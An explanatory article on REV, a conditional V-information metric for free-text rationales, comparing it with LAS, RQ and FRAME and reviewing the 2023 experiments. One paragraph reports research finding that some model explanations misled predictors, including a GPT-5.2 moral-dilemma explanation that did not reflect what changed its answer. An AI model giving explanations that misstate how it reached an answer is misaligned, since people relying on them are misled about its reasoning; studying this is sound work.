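# Xiang Ren and REV: measuring the new information in free-text rationales

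## Why earlier scores could not tell a reason from a restatement

REV (Rationale Evaluation with conditional V-information) is an automatic score for free-text rationales, the explanations that people or language models write in ordinary sentences to justify an answer. It estimates how much information a rationale adds in support of an answer beyond a sentence that only joins the question to the answer. V-information is the information about an answer that a chosen family of models can extract from a text.

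Hanjie Chen, then a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, led the work on *REV* during a 2022 internship at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2023) presented it at ACL, a major computational linguistics conference. Xiang Ren, of the University of Southern California (USC) and AI2, is the third of six authors, and Chen lists Ren as one of the internship's three mentors.

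For example, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith discuss the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020). The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale for "have fun" is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." A language model picked the same answer and explained it with "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do."

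The human sentence isn't deep, but it supplies a link: eating with friends usually goes with having a good time. The model's sentence puts the answer into the words of the question and stops there. Chen and colleagues call this a vacuous rationale, a sentence that joins the question and the label into a statement and adds no reason. (The label is the answer under explanation, right or wrong. The gold label is the one that the dataset marks as correct.)

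Supporting the label, adding information, being true and being faithful are four separate properties. Both sentences support the label, but only the human one adds anything to the question and the label. The model's sentence is doubtful, since people eating hamburgers are presumably also trying to eat. Nobody can tell from either sentence alone whether it is faithful, meaning whether it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

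REV addresses whether a rationale supports an answer and adds information. Chen and colleagues state that the score ignores factual accuracy, and that a rationale for a wrong answer can still receive a positive score. REV also does not test faithfulness, because it is computed from the text of the rationale without examining the model that wrote it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already urged researchers to keep such criteria separate. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic.

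### Simulatability and leaked answers

The scores that came before REV grew out of an experiment that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A person sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The model's simulatability is how well an observer can do this. If the observer does better with the explanation than without it, the explanation has presumably conveyed something useful. Human observers are slow and expensive, so later researchers mostly replaced them with a second trained model, called a simulator or evaluator.

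Hase and Bansal pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that the prediction task is trivial for many explanation methods because the explanation directly reveals the output. Free-text rationales are especially prone to this, since it is hard to explain an answer in plain sentences without mentioning it. A rationale has label leakage if it states or paraphrases the label, so that an evaluator can predict the label without any reasoning.

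Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to control for leakage. Researchers at the time mostly graded generated explanations by their word overlap with human ones, which has a nasty failure: if the correct answer is A and the model says B, an explanation that argues for A gets the higher grade. Their replacement, LAS, starts from the simulator's accuracy. Let $x$ be the question, $\hat{y}$ the model's label and $\hat{r}$ its rationale, and let $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{r}]$ equal 1 if the simulator predicts $\hat{y}$ from the question and the rationale together, and 0 otherwise. The gain on example $i$ is

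$$g_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{r}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i],$$

which can only be −1, 0 or 1.

The leakage test hides the question and gives the simulator the rationale alone. If the simulator still predicts the label, the rationale counts as leaking ($k_i = 1$), and otherwise as non-leaking ($k_i = 0$). One simulator handles all three conditions, because Hase and colleagues randomly dropped either the question or the rationale from its input during training. LAS then averages the gain inside each group and takes the midpoint:

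$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0} g_i + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1} g_i\right)$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the non-leaking and leaking groups. LAS gives the groups equal weight whatever their sizes, so it can differ a lot from the plain average. In a made-up set of 100 rationales, 90 leak and have a mean gain of 0.2, while 10 don't leak and have a mean gain of −0.1. The plain average is (90 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.17. LAS is (0.2 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.05, because each non-leaking rationale counts nine times as much as a leaking one.

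Real data is about as lopsided. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of human rationales leak on CoS-E, the commonsense dataset that contains the hamburger question, and about 97% on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. So on e-SNLI, the roughly 3% of human rationales that don't leak determine half of the LAS score. Hase and colleagues say that leakage does not make an explanation bad, and the adjustment is meant to stop leakage from dominating the average.

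To test how well the simulator stands in for a person, three of the authors played its part on 600 examples. Their leakage judgments correlated with the simulator's at 0.53, and their example-level gains at only 0.29. The simulator also failed to flag 87 of the 428 rationales from which a human could name the answer. In a separate task where crowdworkers rated explanations, the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. People may like having the answer repeated to them, or good explanations may tend to give the answer away, and the ratings are consistent with both.

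RQ, or Rationale Quality, is the simpler score that Wiegreffe and colleagues used. It replaces the model's label with the gold label $y^*$ and drops the leakage groups:

$$\text{RQ} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[y^*_i \mid x_i, \hat{r}_i] - \mathbb{1}[y^*_i \mid x_i]\right)$$

They switched because their experiments added noise to a model's input until its outputs degraded, and a simulator often can't predict a label that is no longer a legible answer. They acknowledge that this makes a low RQ ambiguous, since the rationale can be poor or can argue clearly for the wrong answer. If the model answers "indigestion" and argues for it well, the evaluator may stop predicting the gold label "have fun", and the example scores −1. On the first version of CoS-E, human rationales raised accuracy by 21.26 points, while those of a model that produced answer and rationale together lowered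 it by 6.21. Some of that gap comes from the model's wrong answers, but RQ can't show how much.

### Full marks for a restatement

Chen and colleagues give an example of a vacuous rationale for the question of where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh: "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If the evaluator answers wrongly from the question alone, it can copy "refrigerator" from this sentence, and the gain is 1, the highest possible value. In the same case, a real reason such as "Cold slows the growth of mould, and a refrigerator is cold" also gives a gain of 1. If the evaluator already answers correctly without a rationale, both sentences get 0. The real reason can even score lower than the restatement if the evaluator fails to make the inference that the restatement makes unnecessary.

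RQ is a plain average of such gains, so it cannot tell a reason from a restatement. LAS separates leaking rationales from non-leaking ones, but this doesn't help much. A restatement falls in the leaking group, where its gain is still 1, because grouping changes only an example's weight. Most real reasons fall in the same group. If 85% or 97% of human rationales leak, then leaking is a very poor sign that a rationale is empty. And if every rationale in a test set leaks, as a set of pure restatements should, the non-leaking group has no members and its half of the formula is undefined.

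A rationale can leak the label and still give a reason, as in "Mushrooms keep in the refrigerator because cold slows mould." An accuracy-based score measures only whether the evaluator got the label right, not whether the rationale gives a reason. REV uses a vacuous sentence, one that only restates the label, as its baseline and compares the probabilities that evaluators assign to the label, so a restatement should score near zero. Leaked labels cause problems for REV too, which is why RORA, a 2024 score, is designed to resist them.

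Newer and larger simulators have not removed the problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models learn to predict a classifier's outputs from examples and explanations. They hid the class names behind tags such as "Class_0" to stop the simulators from just solving the task themselves. They also added a baseline "explanation" that only names the predicted class, for instance "surgeon". It beat every other concept-based method they tested because it revealed which tag stood for which class. Unlike in LAS and RQ, the simulator sees no explanation for the cases on which it is scored, but leaking the label still raises the score.

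One solution is to tell the observer the answer at the start. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a predictor model the original question and the answer of the model under study, then had it predict that model's answer to a slightly changed question, with and without the explanation. Restating the original answer doesn't help because the predictor already has it. Across 18 recent models, explanations produced 11% to 37% of the largest possible improvement in accuracy. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2's answer to a moral dilemma was not to swerve a car, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but its answer changed to swerving when the pedestrians' genders were swapped. These results are evidence about faithfulness, which REV does not measure.

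### FRAME and the case for consistency

Ren had worked on these scores from another direction. In 2022 Ren's group at USC, together with researchers at Meta AI, asked how anyone would know whether a rationale score was reliable in the first place. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, described LAS, RQ and their relatives as measures of rationale-label consistency and proposed three axioms for them:

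1. A good score gives its highest value to the reference rationale, which is simply the model's predicted label used as its own rationale.
2. It stays put when a rewording preserves the rationale's meaning, and moves when the meaning changes.
3. It doesn't depend on how good the model under study is at its task.

Nobody knows the correct consistency score for an arbitrary sentence. But nothing can be more consistent with a label than the label itself, so the first axiom uses it as a reference point for testing.

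No existing score satisfied all three axioms on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E. Chan and colleagues blamed pretraining, in which simulators train on large text collections before learning the task, because it mixes what the simulator already knows with what the rationale contributes. They built a variant whose simulators start from random weights. On e-SNLI, giving the simulator the predicted label raised accuracy by 54.77 points under this variant and by 9.10 under a score close to LAS, but lowered it by 1.70 under the score used for RQ. Averaged over the datasets, the variant beat the strongest alternatives by 41.7% on the first axiom and 42.9% on the third. The RQ-style score did best overall on the second axiom.

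Part of the improvement probably comes from a lower baseline. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments, a pretrained model got about 91% of e-SNLI right from the input alone, so a rationale could add at most about nine points. A simulator without pretraining starts with lower accuracy, which leaves more room for a rationale to raise it. This makes the rationale's effect easier to see, but the simulator is also worse at interpreting text than the model whose explanations it is used to evaluate.

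Chan and colleagues also ran a small version of the first test on people. Five annotators worked through 50 CoS-E questions. The researchers shifted every letter one place in the alphabet, so "hello" became "ifmmp", to take away the annotators' "pretraining". Seeing the predicted label raised the annotators' accuracy by 71.6 points on the enciphered questions and by 51.6 on the ordinary ones.

The paper acknowledges that the reference rationale gets the top consistency score yet reveals very little about anyone's reasoning. The simulator also has to be a different model from the one under study, because a model would predict its own answers perfectly. Any claim about faithfulness therefore rests on the strong assumption that the two models reason alike. The paper concludes that work on rationale evaluation should move beyond consistency.

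Ren co-wrote two papers that treat a restated answer in opposite ways. FRAME's first axiom gives the bare label the highest score, while REV is designed to score a restated answer near zero. Both can be right, because they measure different quantities. Consistency measures how firmly a rationale points to one label, and the word "refrigerator" points to the label "refrigerator" as firmly as anything can. REV measures what a rationale adds for a reader who already has the restated answer, so repeating that answer adds nothing. The two conflict only if someone takes either score as the overall quality of a rationale. Chan and colleagues caution against reading consistency that way, and Chen and colleagues recommend using REV alongside ordinary measures of accuracy.

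## How a REV score is computed

To measure what a rationale adds for a reader who already has the restated answer, Chen and colleagues start from conditional mutual information, a quantity in Claude Shannon's information theory. Let $Y$ be the label, $R$ the rationale and $B$ the vacuous baseline sentence. Then

$$I(Y; R \mid B) = I(Y; R, B) - I(Y; B).$$

A REV score is the information the rationale and baseline together provide about the label, minus the information the baseline provides alone. If the rationale only repeats the baseline, the score is zero.

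Nobody can compute this directly, because the formula needs the true probability of every combination of label, rationale and baseline, and researchers only have a finite sample. Estimates from samples are unreliable for data as varied as text. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out that one popular estimator can never return more than the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch. The variance of another estimator grows at least exponentially with the true value. Shannon's definition also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which no language model or person has.

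### Information that a model can use

Xu and colleagues illustrate the computing problem with an encrypted text and its plain version. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out either one from the other, so both have the same mutual information with, say, the topic of the message. Unlike mutual information, V-information reflects how much more a real reader learns about the topic from the plain version.

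The $\mathcal{V}$ stands for a predictive family, the set of models that the reader may use. It could be every possible setting of the weights in one neural network. A model $f$ in the family takes a text $x$, or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for each label, written $f[x](y)$. The V-entropy of the label, with and without the text, is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right].$$

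The penalty $-\log f[x](y)$ is 0 if the model gives the actual label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that models in the family can achieve or approach. V-information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, is how much V-entropy falls when the model gets the text, so it equals $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$.

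For ordinary language models, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the topic, while the plain text has plenty. Decryption therefore creates usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory, processing a text can never increase its information about anything else. The two theories agree if the family contains every possible function.

V-information is also much easier to estimate. Standard classifier training already minimises this penalty, so a researcher can train one model with the text and one without it, then compare their average penalties on held-out examples. Xu and colleagues prove limits on the estimation error, which are tighter for simpler families and larger samples.

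### Information beyond a baseline

REV needs a version of V-information for a reader who already has the baseline. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced one for work on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a network's internal representation of a word. Researchers had usually compared a probe trained on the representation with one trained on a simple baseline, such as the word's identity.

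That comparison can be very misleading. Suppose a representation encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the representation does worse than the baseline, the word's identity, and looks useless even though it has the information the baseline lacks.

Hewitt and colleagues' solution, conditional probing, trains one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the representation together. The difference between their average penalties estimates the conditional V-information. In REV's notation this is $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B)$, which equals $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B)$, the V-entropy given the baseline alone, minus $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R, B)$, the V-entropy given both the baseline and the rationale.

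Hewitt and colleagues tried conditional probing on ELMo, an older language model. Under the usual comparison, information about part of speech fell from 0.20 bits to 0.16 between the model's two upper layers. Under conditional probing it fell from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word's identity already supplied.

The rationale "Cold slows the growth of mould" never mentions a refrigerator, so an evaluator that saw only one sentence would probably find it harder to predict "refrigerator" from this rationale than from a plain restatement. If the evaluator sees both, the rationale only has to add what the restatement lacks.

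### From a rationale to a number

Chen and colleagues first build the baseline. For commonsense questions, they use T5-3B, a version of Google's T5 language model with about three billion parameters, fine-tuned to turn a question and an answer into a statement. This model produced the restatement in the mushroom example, "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

For inference tasks, each baseline starts as a template stating that the premise "implies", "contradicts" or "is not related to" the hypothesis. Another model then paraphrases the filled-in template so that the evaluators can't simply memorise three fixed phrases. For the label "entailment", one such baseline is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach".

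Next they fine-tune two evaluators from the smaller T5 Large. One, $g'$, receives only the baseline $b$, while the other, $g$, receives the rationale $r$ followed by $b$. The training examples use gold labels and human rationales, and each evaluator learns to maximize the gold label's probability.

After training, they can score any rationale $r$ for any label $y$ on a question $x$:

$$\text{REV}(x, y, r) = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y).$$

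The score for a whole test set is the average over its items. (The paper's pseudocode prints $g$ in both terms, but the equation and the description of the training have two separate models.)

Neither evaluator receives the original question or the answer choices as a separate input, so $g'$ has to produce "refrigerator" from the mushroom sentence alone. Much of its uncertainty is presumably about which words in the sentence were the answer. This is odd, because a person judging the rationale would have the question. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *RORA*, and their score gives the question to the evaluators.

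### What the sign means

The probabilities in this table are made up, and the logarithms are natural. All three rationales are for the label "refrigerator".

| Rationale | Probability from baseline alone | Probability from rationale and baseline | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cold slows the growth of mould, and a refrigerator is cold." | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
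| "Mushrooms keep best in a warm pantry." | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 |

Each score is the logarithm of a ratio. The first rationale multiplies the label's probability by 2.2, so its score is the natural logarithm of 2.2, which is 0.79. In base 2 it would be 1.14 bits. The average of the three scores is negative (−0.20) because the bad rationale loses more than the good one gains.

A positive score means the rationale made the label more probable than the baseline did, which Chen and colleagues interpret as new information supporting the label. A score of zero means the rationale added nothing. A negative score means it made the label less probable, usually because it points to a different answer or to none. For example, they report that a rationale saying people call it "run" when they go for a run scored −1.06 for the label "falling down". A rationale can also get a negative score for being too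 vague. "Popcorn can be found in a public place" scored −1.27 for the label "movie theater", on a question that had already mentioned a public place.

A rationale for a wrong answer can score well because the formula doesn't compare the rationale's label with the gold label. REV uses gold labels only to train the evaluators to predict the answer that a text supports. At scoring time, the baseline contains whichever label the rationale supports, and both evaluators give a probability for that label.

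One of the paper's examples asks what is likely to happen if you do housework all day. The gold label is "get tired", and a model's rationale for it scored 1.36. After Chen and colleagues added noise to the model's input, the model answered "backache" and explained that backache means being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line. This rationale scored 1.33. The answer doesn't match the gold label and the explanation is silly, but the text is clearly about backache.

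### The ceiling

No probability can exceed 1, so $\log g[r,b](y)$ can't exceed 0. It follows that

$$\text{REV}(x, y, r) \le -\log g'[b](y).$$

The highest possible score is 0.92 if the baseline alone gives the label a probability of 0.40, but only 0.01 if it gives 0.99, however good the rationale is. The score has no lower limit, because the label's probability can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

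REV therefore needs a baseline that does not already determine the label, as Jiang and colleagues also point out. But the baseline is a sentence built to contain the label. If a reader with unlimited computing power could always recover the label from that sentence, no rationale could add information about the label, and the conditional mutual information would always be zero. REV's scores are useful only to the extent that $g'$ fails to recover the label from the baseline.

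Inference tasks are especially prone to this because they have only three labels, and a word like "indicates" almost reveals that the label is "entailment". A low average REV on such a dataset could mean that the rationales are uninformative, or that the baseline already predicts the labels too well for any rationale to score high. The average of $-\log g'[b](y)$ would help distinguish these cases, since it is the highest average REV that any rationales for those labels could reach.

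Readers can also use the ceiling to work backwards from published scores. Chen and colleagues report a score of 2.11 for a human rationale explaining that dogs communicate with a bark. If their logarithms are natural, the baseline evaluator can't have given "bark" a probability above 0.12. An unrelated sentence about the same word, "Bark is covering", scored −4.37 on the same question, which under the same assumption means it lowered the label's probability by a factor of about 79.

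A more worrying case comes from CoS-E, where a question asks what you might do plenty of when you get together with friends to watch a film. The label is "have fun". A model's rationale repeated the question with "fun" in the blank, and this vacuous rationale scored 1.47. The baseline evaluator must have given "have fun" a probability of at most 0.23.

REV is designed to give a restatement a score of zero, but the formula does not guarantee this. The two evaluators are separately trained networks, and $g$ may predict the label more easily when the text states it twice in slightly different words. A high score can therefore come from this repetition as well as from a real reason.

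### Why scores can be negative when V-information cannot

Conditional V-information is never negative. Hewitt and colleagues prove this for predictive families that satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If a model in the family can make certain predictions with an extra input held constant, the family must also contain a model that makes the same predictions whatever that input is. A neural network can ignore the extra input by setting the weights on it to zero. The best model with the rationale and the baseline is therefore at least as good, on average, as the best model with the baseline alone.

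That guarantee applies to an average, so individual items can still have negative scores. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, two of whom later co-wrote the REV paper, introduced the item-level version of V-information that REV adapts. They note that a model can still predict an item correctly when the item's score is negative. For example, a rationale that lowers the label's probability from 0.95 to 0.70 scores −0.31, but the label is still the most likely answer. A negative REV score is therefore weaker evidence against a rationale than it may seem.

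Averages can be negative too, if the rationales differ from those in the training data. Ethayarajh and colleagues' estimates assume that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues train $g$ on human rationales for gold labels, then apply it to rationales that models wrote, sometimes for wrong labels. The weights that work best for human rationales may work poorly on these. Weights that ignore the rationales might give better predictions, but $g$'s weights are fixed after training.

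Such an average is not strictly an estimate of conditional V-information. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the same about averages over any subset of the data, though they still find them useful for comparing how difficult the subsets are for a model. Frey and Ethayarajh repeat the warning in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses V-information to measure how product listings on Etsy influence AI agents. They add that training a large model is not guaranteed to find the best model in its family. Even for held-out human rationales with gold labels, where the distributions do match, REV is an estimate that relies on both evaluators being close to optimal.

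Overfitting can make estimates of V-information unreliable. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models for ten passes through SNLI, the inference dataset that e-SNLI is based on. By the last pass, the V-information estimates were at their lowest, although accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak. The models had begun assigning lower probabilities to the correct labels long before they started choosing wrong ones. In REV, overfitting could push the score in either direction, because a worse $g$ lowers it and a worse $g'$ raises it.

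### Choices that change the score

A REV score belongs to a rationale together with a particular pair of evaluators. Chen and colleagues name three choices that matter:

- **The evaluator's architecture.** A larger predictive family can only lower V-entropy or leave it unchanged. But conditional V-information is the difference between two V-entropies, so it may go up or down when a stronger model replaces a weaker one.
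- **The training rationales.** If these are poor, $g$ has little reason to pay attention to rationales at all. One CoS-E question asks where people who experimented with combustible mixtures kept a fire extinguisher. The label is "chemistry lab", and the human rationale reads "mixtures mixing fruitsa". An evaluator trained on enough rationales like this may give low scores to good explanations.
- **The wording of the baseline.** Chen and colleagues tested only one way of building it and left the alternatives to future work. In the mushroom example, suppose that a clearer baseline sentence raised the label's probability from 0.40 to 0.60, while the probability with the rationale stayed at 0.88. The score would fall from 0.79 to 0.38 without any change to the rationale.

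These effects can be large. Using T5 Large evaluators, Chen and colleagues got an average REV score of 0.79 for the human rationales in ECQA, a commonsense dataset with more careful explanations than CoS-E. Jiang and colleagues got 0.28 for ECQA's human rationales using the smaller T5-base. Their runs may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough that comparing REV scores across papers is unsafe unless the evaluators are the same.

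## What the 2023 experiments found

REV scores depend on the evaluators, so it is safest to compare rationales scored by the same two evaluators. Chen and colleagues trained a separate pair of T5 Large evaluators for each of four datasets, then used each pair to compare human rationales with ones written by language models.

The models all date from 2022 or earlier. T5 Large wrote most of the rationales, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA wrote the rest. All three are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence about REV than about how well current models explain their answers. The same team had already reported results on the four datasets and on GPT-3 in a 2022 workshop paper, *Information-Theoretic Evaluation of Free-Text Rationales with Conditional V-Information*.

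### Four datasets and four kinds of rationale

ECQA and CoS-E both contain explanations of answers to questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. ECQA's annotators also had to explain why the other four options were wrong. The ECQA test set has 2,194 questions, and the CoS-E test set has 1,221.

QuaRTz has 784 test questions about how quantities relate, each with two options. One is whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. Each question comes with a general statement, in this case that a denser substance weighs more than the same volume of a less dense one. Chen and colleagues used these statements as the human rationales, although nobody wrote them as explanations. The fourth dataset, e-SNLI, has 9,824 test items for the inference task with three labels.

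They compared four kinds of rationale-label pair:

- **Human:** the gold label with the rationale supplied in the dataset.
- **Gold label given:** T5 Large receives the question and the gold label, and writes a rationale for that label.
- **Label first:** T5 Large receives only the question and its options, picks an answer, then explains it.
- **Rationale first:** T5 Large writes a rationale from the question and its options, then gives an answer.

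When the model picks the answer itself, the answer can be wrong. Chen and colleagues expected the rationale and answer to fit together least well when the model writes the rationale first, since it has not yet stated an answer.

| Dataset | Human | Gold label given | Label first | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
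| QuaRTz | 1.392 | 1.370 | 1.345 | 1.017 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

On every dataset, T5 Large's rationales scored highest when it was given the gold label and lowest when it wrote the rationale before the answer. Human rationales scored highest overall on every dataset except CoS-E.

On ECQA, human rationales scored only about 0.01 higher on REV than those T5 wrote when given the gold label. But Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* that people considered T5's rationales much less useful than human ones. REV may overrate T5's rationales because its evaluators are the same kind of model as T5 and learned from the same human rationales. A rationale that imitates the style of those human rationales would be easy for the evaluators to use.

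### Differences between the datasets

Comparing scores across datasets is riskier because each dataset has its own evaluators and its own kind of baseline sentence. Chen and colleagues still interpret the scores as showing that QuaRTz has the best rationales and that ECQA's are better than CoS-E's.

Good independent evidence supports the second comparison. Sun and colleagues asked people to judge rationales for 120 questions, and they found that 85.8% of the ECQA rationales supplied background knowledge, compared with 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. But 83.3% of the ECQA rationales also leaked the answer, compared with 43.3% for CoS-E. ECQA's higher REV score could come from the extra knowledge, the extra leakage or both.

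Leakage can't explain the scores for human rationales on QuaRTz, because the dataset's general statements are written so that they don't reveal the answer. But the ceiling on REV suggests another problem, because an average score of 1.39 is possible only if the baseline evaluator's average penalty was at least 1.39. That is the penalty for giving the correct label a probability of 0.25 with natural logarithms, or 0.38 with base-2 logarithms.

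Guessing between the two options would give the correct one a probability of 0.5. The baseline evaluator did worse, even though it had a sentence containing the answer. It didn't have the options, so it presumably couldn't tell which word in the sentence was the answer. A statement about weight would help it choose "lighter" over "feathers", and some of QuaRTz's high score may come from this kind of help.

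### Why generated rationales won on CoS-E

On CoS-E, rationales written for a given gold label averaged 0.405, while the human ones averaged 0.242. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the human rationales, many of which are noisy or uninformative. For example, one question is about what a projectile ball must be in to hit anything. The label is "motion", and the human rationale, "if you stand still you get hit", scored −0.14.

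A member of Sun's team had sorted all 1,221 rationales in this test set by hand. About 88% supplied no background knowledge. Roughly half of those leaked the label, and the other half did not do that either. One of these gave "This word is most relevant" as the reason somebody would like a large house.

People also prefer machine-written explanations to CoS-E's. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, showed crowdworkers pairs of explanations for 250 questions. The crowdworkers chose GPT-3's explanation 78.9% of the time and CoS-E's 7.2%, and the rest were ties. GPT-3 worked from examples that the researchers had written carefully. Crowdworkers chose its explanations only about as often as ECQA's.

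But T5 Large's CoS-E rationales are not very informative either, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Its rationale for the projectile question, "a projectile ball can't hit anything if it's not in motion", is a restatement and scored 0.09. Other near-restatements scored much higher. "Chemistry labs deal with combustible mixtures in their experiments" scored 0.74 on the fire extinguisher question, and the "have fun" restatement scored 1.47. The generated rationales therefore lead partly because they repeat the question and answer clearly.

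Chen and colleagues list REV's dependence on good training rationales as a limitation. This limitation affects every CoS-E score, because the evaluators for this dataset were trained on thousands of human rationales like the ones above.

### The tiny e-SNLI scores

The e-SNLI human rationales had an average REV score of only 0.075, and none of the generated kinds reached 0.01. Chen and colleagues say the scores are low because most of these rationales give no reasoning and follow a template for each label, such as "A implies that B" for entailment. Such a sentence is nearly identical to the baseline, so it should add almost no new information.

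The ceiling is another possible cause, although this is an inference that the paper did not test. The wording of the e-SNLI baselines nearly reveals the label. If the baseline evaluator typically gave the correct label a probability of 0.92, no set of rationales could average much above 0.083, and the human score of 0.075 would be close to the maximum.

Human ratings suggest that templates don't fully explain e-SNLI's lower REV score. Wiegreffe and colleagues had crowdworkers rate from −1 to 1 whether explanations contained new information. The ratings averaged 0.6 for ECQA, 0.2 for e-SNLI and 0.1 for CoS-E. The crowdworkers thus saw at least as much new information in e-SNLI's explanations as in CoS-E's, but CoS-E's REV score is three times as high.

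### Agreement with people

To compare REV with human judgment, Chen and colleagues took 230 questions from the ECQA test set and collected all four kinds of rationale for each. Three crowdworkers rated each rationale. They first said whether it justified the answer. If they said yes, they rated how much information it added beyond the question and answer, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough).

An explanation scored −1 if most raters said it didn't justify its answer. Otherwise, its score was the average of the ratings. The instructions warned raters that the answer could be wrong and told them to ignore logical and grammatical mistakes. REV ignores the same things, so the test is fair, but the ratings don't measure overall quality.

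The crowdworkers ranked the four groups in the same order as REV: human, gold label given, label first, rationale first. But LAS and RQ both ranked rationale first above label first.

The matching order is modest evidence, because a random order of four groups would match one time in 24. Much of the order was also easy to predict, since human rationales should beat a small model's, and a model should do better when it is told the correct answer. The comparison that favours REV over LAS and RQ is between label-first and rationale-first, where REV's averages on the full test set differ by only 0.024.

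Group averages also can't show whether REV agrees with people about individual rationales. A score that rewarded only some stylistic habit of human annotators could order the groups correctly while ranking the rationales within each group at random. Testing for agreement on individual rationales requires comparing scores with ratings item by item, as Jiang and colleagues later did for RORA.

Chen and colleagues scored the ECQA rationales with four evaluator architectures, and all four ranked the groups of rationales in the same order. The scores differed, with T5 Large extracting the most information each time. This supports using REV to rank groups of rationales, but not treating a particular value as meaningful on its own. All four architectures were used with the same dataset, so they could share any flaws learned from its rationales.

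### Restatements and irrelevant sentences

Chen and colleagues also scored vacuous rationales on ECQA. These rationales scored high on LAS and RQ, as expected from the design of those metrics, but low on REV.

Two of the paper's human rationales illustrate the difference. For a question about a dangerous outdoor activity for children, the rationale for "sun themselves" is just that sunning themselves is dangerous and children shouldn't do it. It received the maximum gain of 1 under both LAS and RQ, but 0.28 under REV. For a question about how a person goes to space, the rationale is that people use a specially designed vehicle called a space shuttle. It received 0 under both LAS and RQ and 0.32 under REV, so REV ranked the better rationale higher, but only by 0.04.

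In a harder test, Chen and colleagues used sentences that mention the label and contain new information but are unrelated to the question. They picked 250 gold labels from ECQA and found a sentence about each in GenericsKB, a large collection of general statements. These sentences had an average REV of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human rationales for the same labels. For a question about which form of government goes with kingdoms, "Monarchies are countries" scored −0.94, while the human rationale scored 0.65.

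The gap is large, but an average of 0.26 still counts as positive support from sentences that mostly explain nothing. For a question about where you would put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43. The human rationale, which says that a driveway is near the house and a car can go there, scored only slightly higher, at 0.48. The first rationale is false, but REV does not measure factual accuracy.

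Repetition probably contributes too. The baseline and the GenericsKB sentence both mention a driveway, so an evaluator can predict the answer from the shared word. Sun and colleagues found that all ECQA rationales begin by explaining the correct option, so evaluators trained on ECQA may also learn to find the answer at the start. These cues don't always work, as "Bark is covering" also begins with its label but scored −4.37.

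### Adding noise to the question

Chen and colleagues next tested whether scores fall when a model's explanations get worse. They added random noise to T5 Large's internal representation of the question's words, increasing the variance in steps up to 30, and scored the resulting labels and rationales. The method comes from the earlier experiments with RQ.

One question was about what happens if you don't pay attention when bathing. Without noise, the rationale-first model generated a rationale saying that inattention can make a person slip and fall, answered "slip and fall", and scored 1.28. At a noise variance of 20, it generated "Paying attention means paying attention to something", answered "reading newspaper", and scored −0.15. At 30, the answer was "slip and fall" again, but the rationale ended in gibberish. The score was −0.85, though someone checking only the answer would have found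 nothing wrong.

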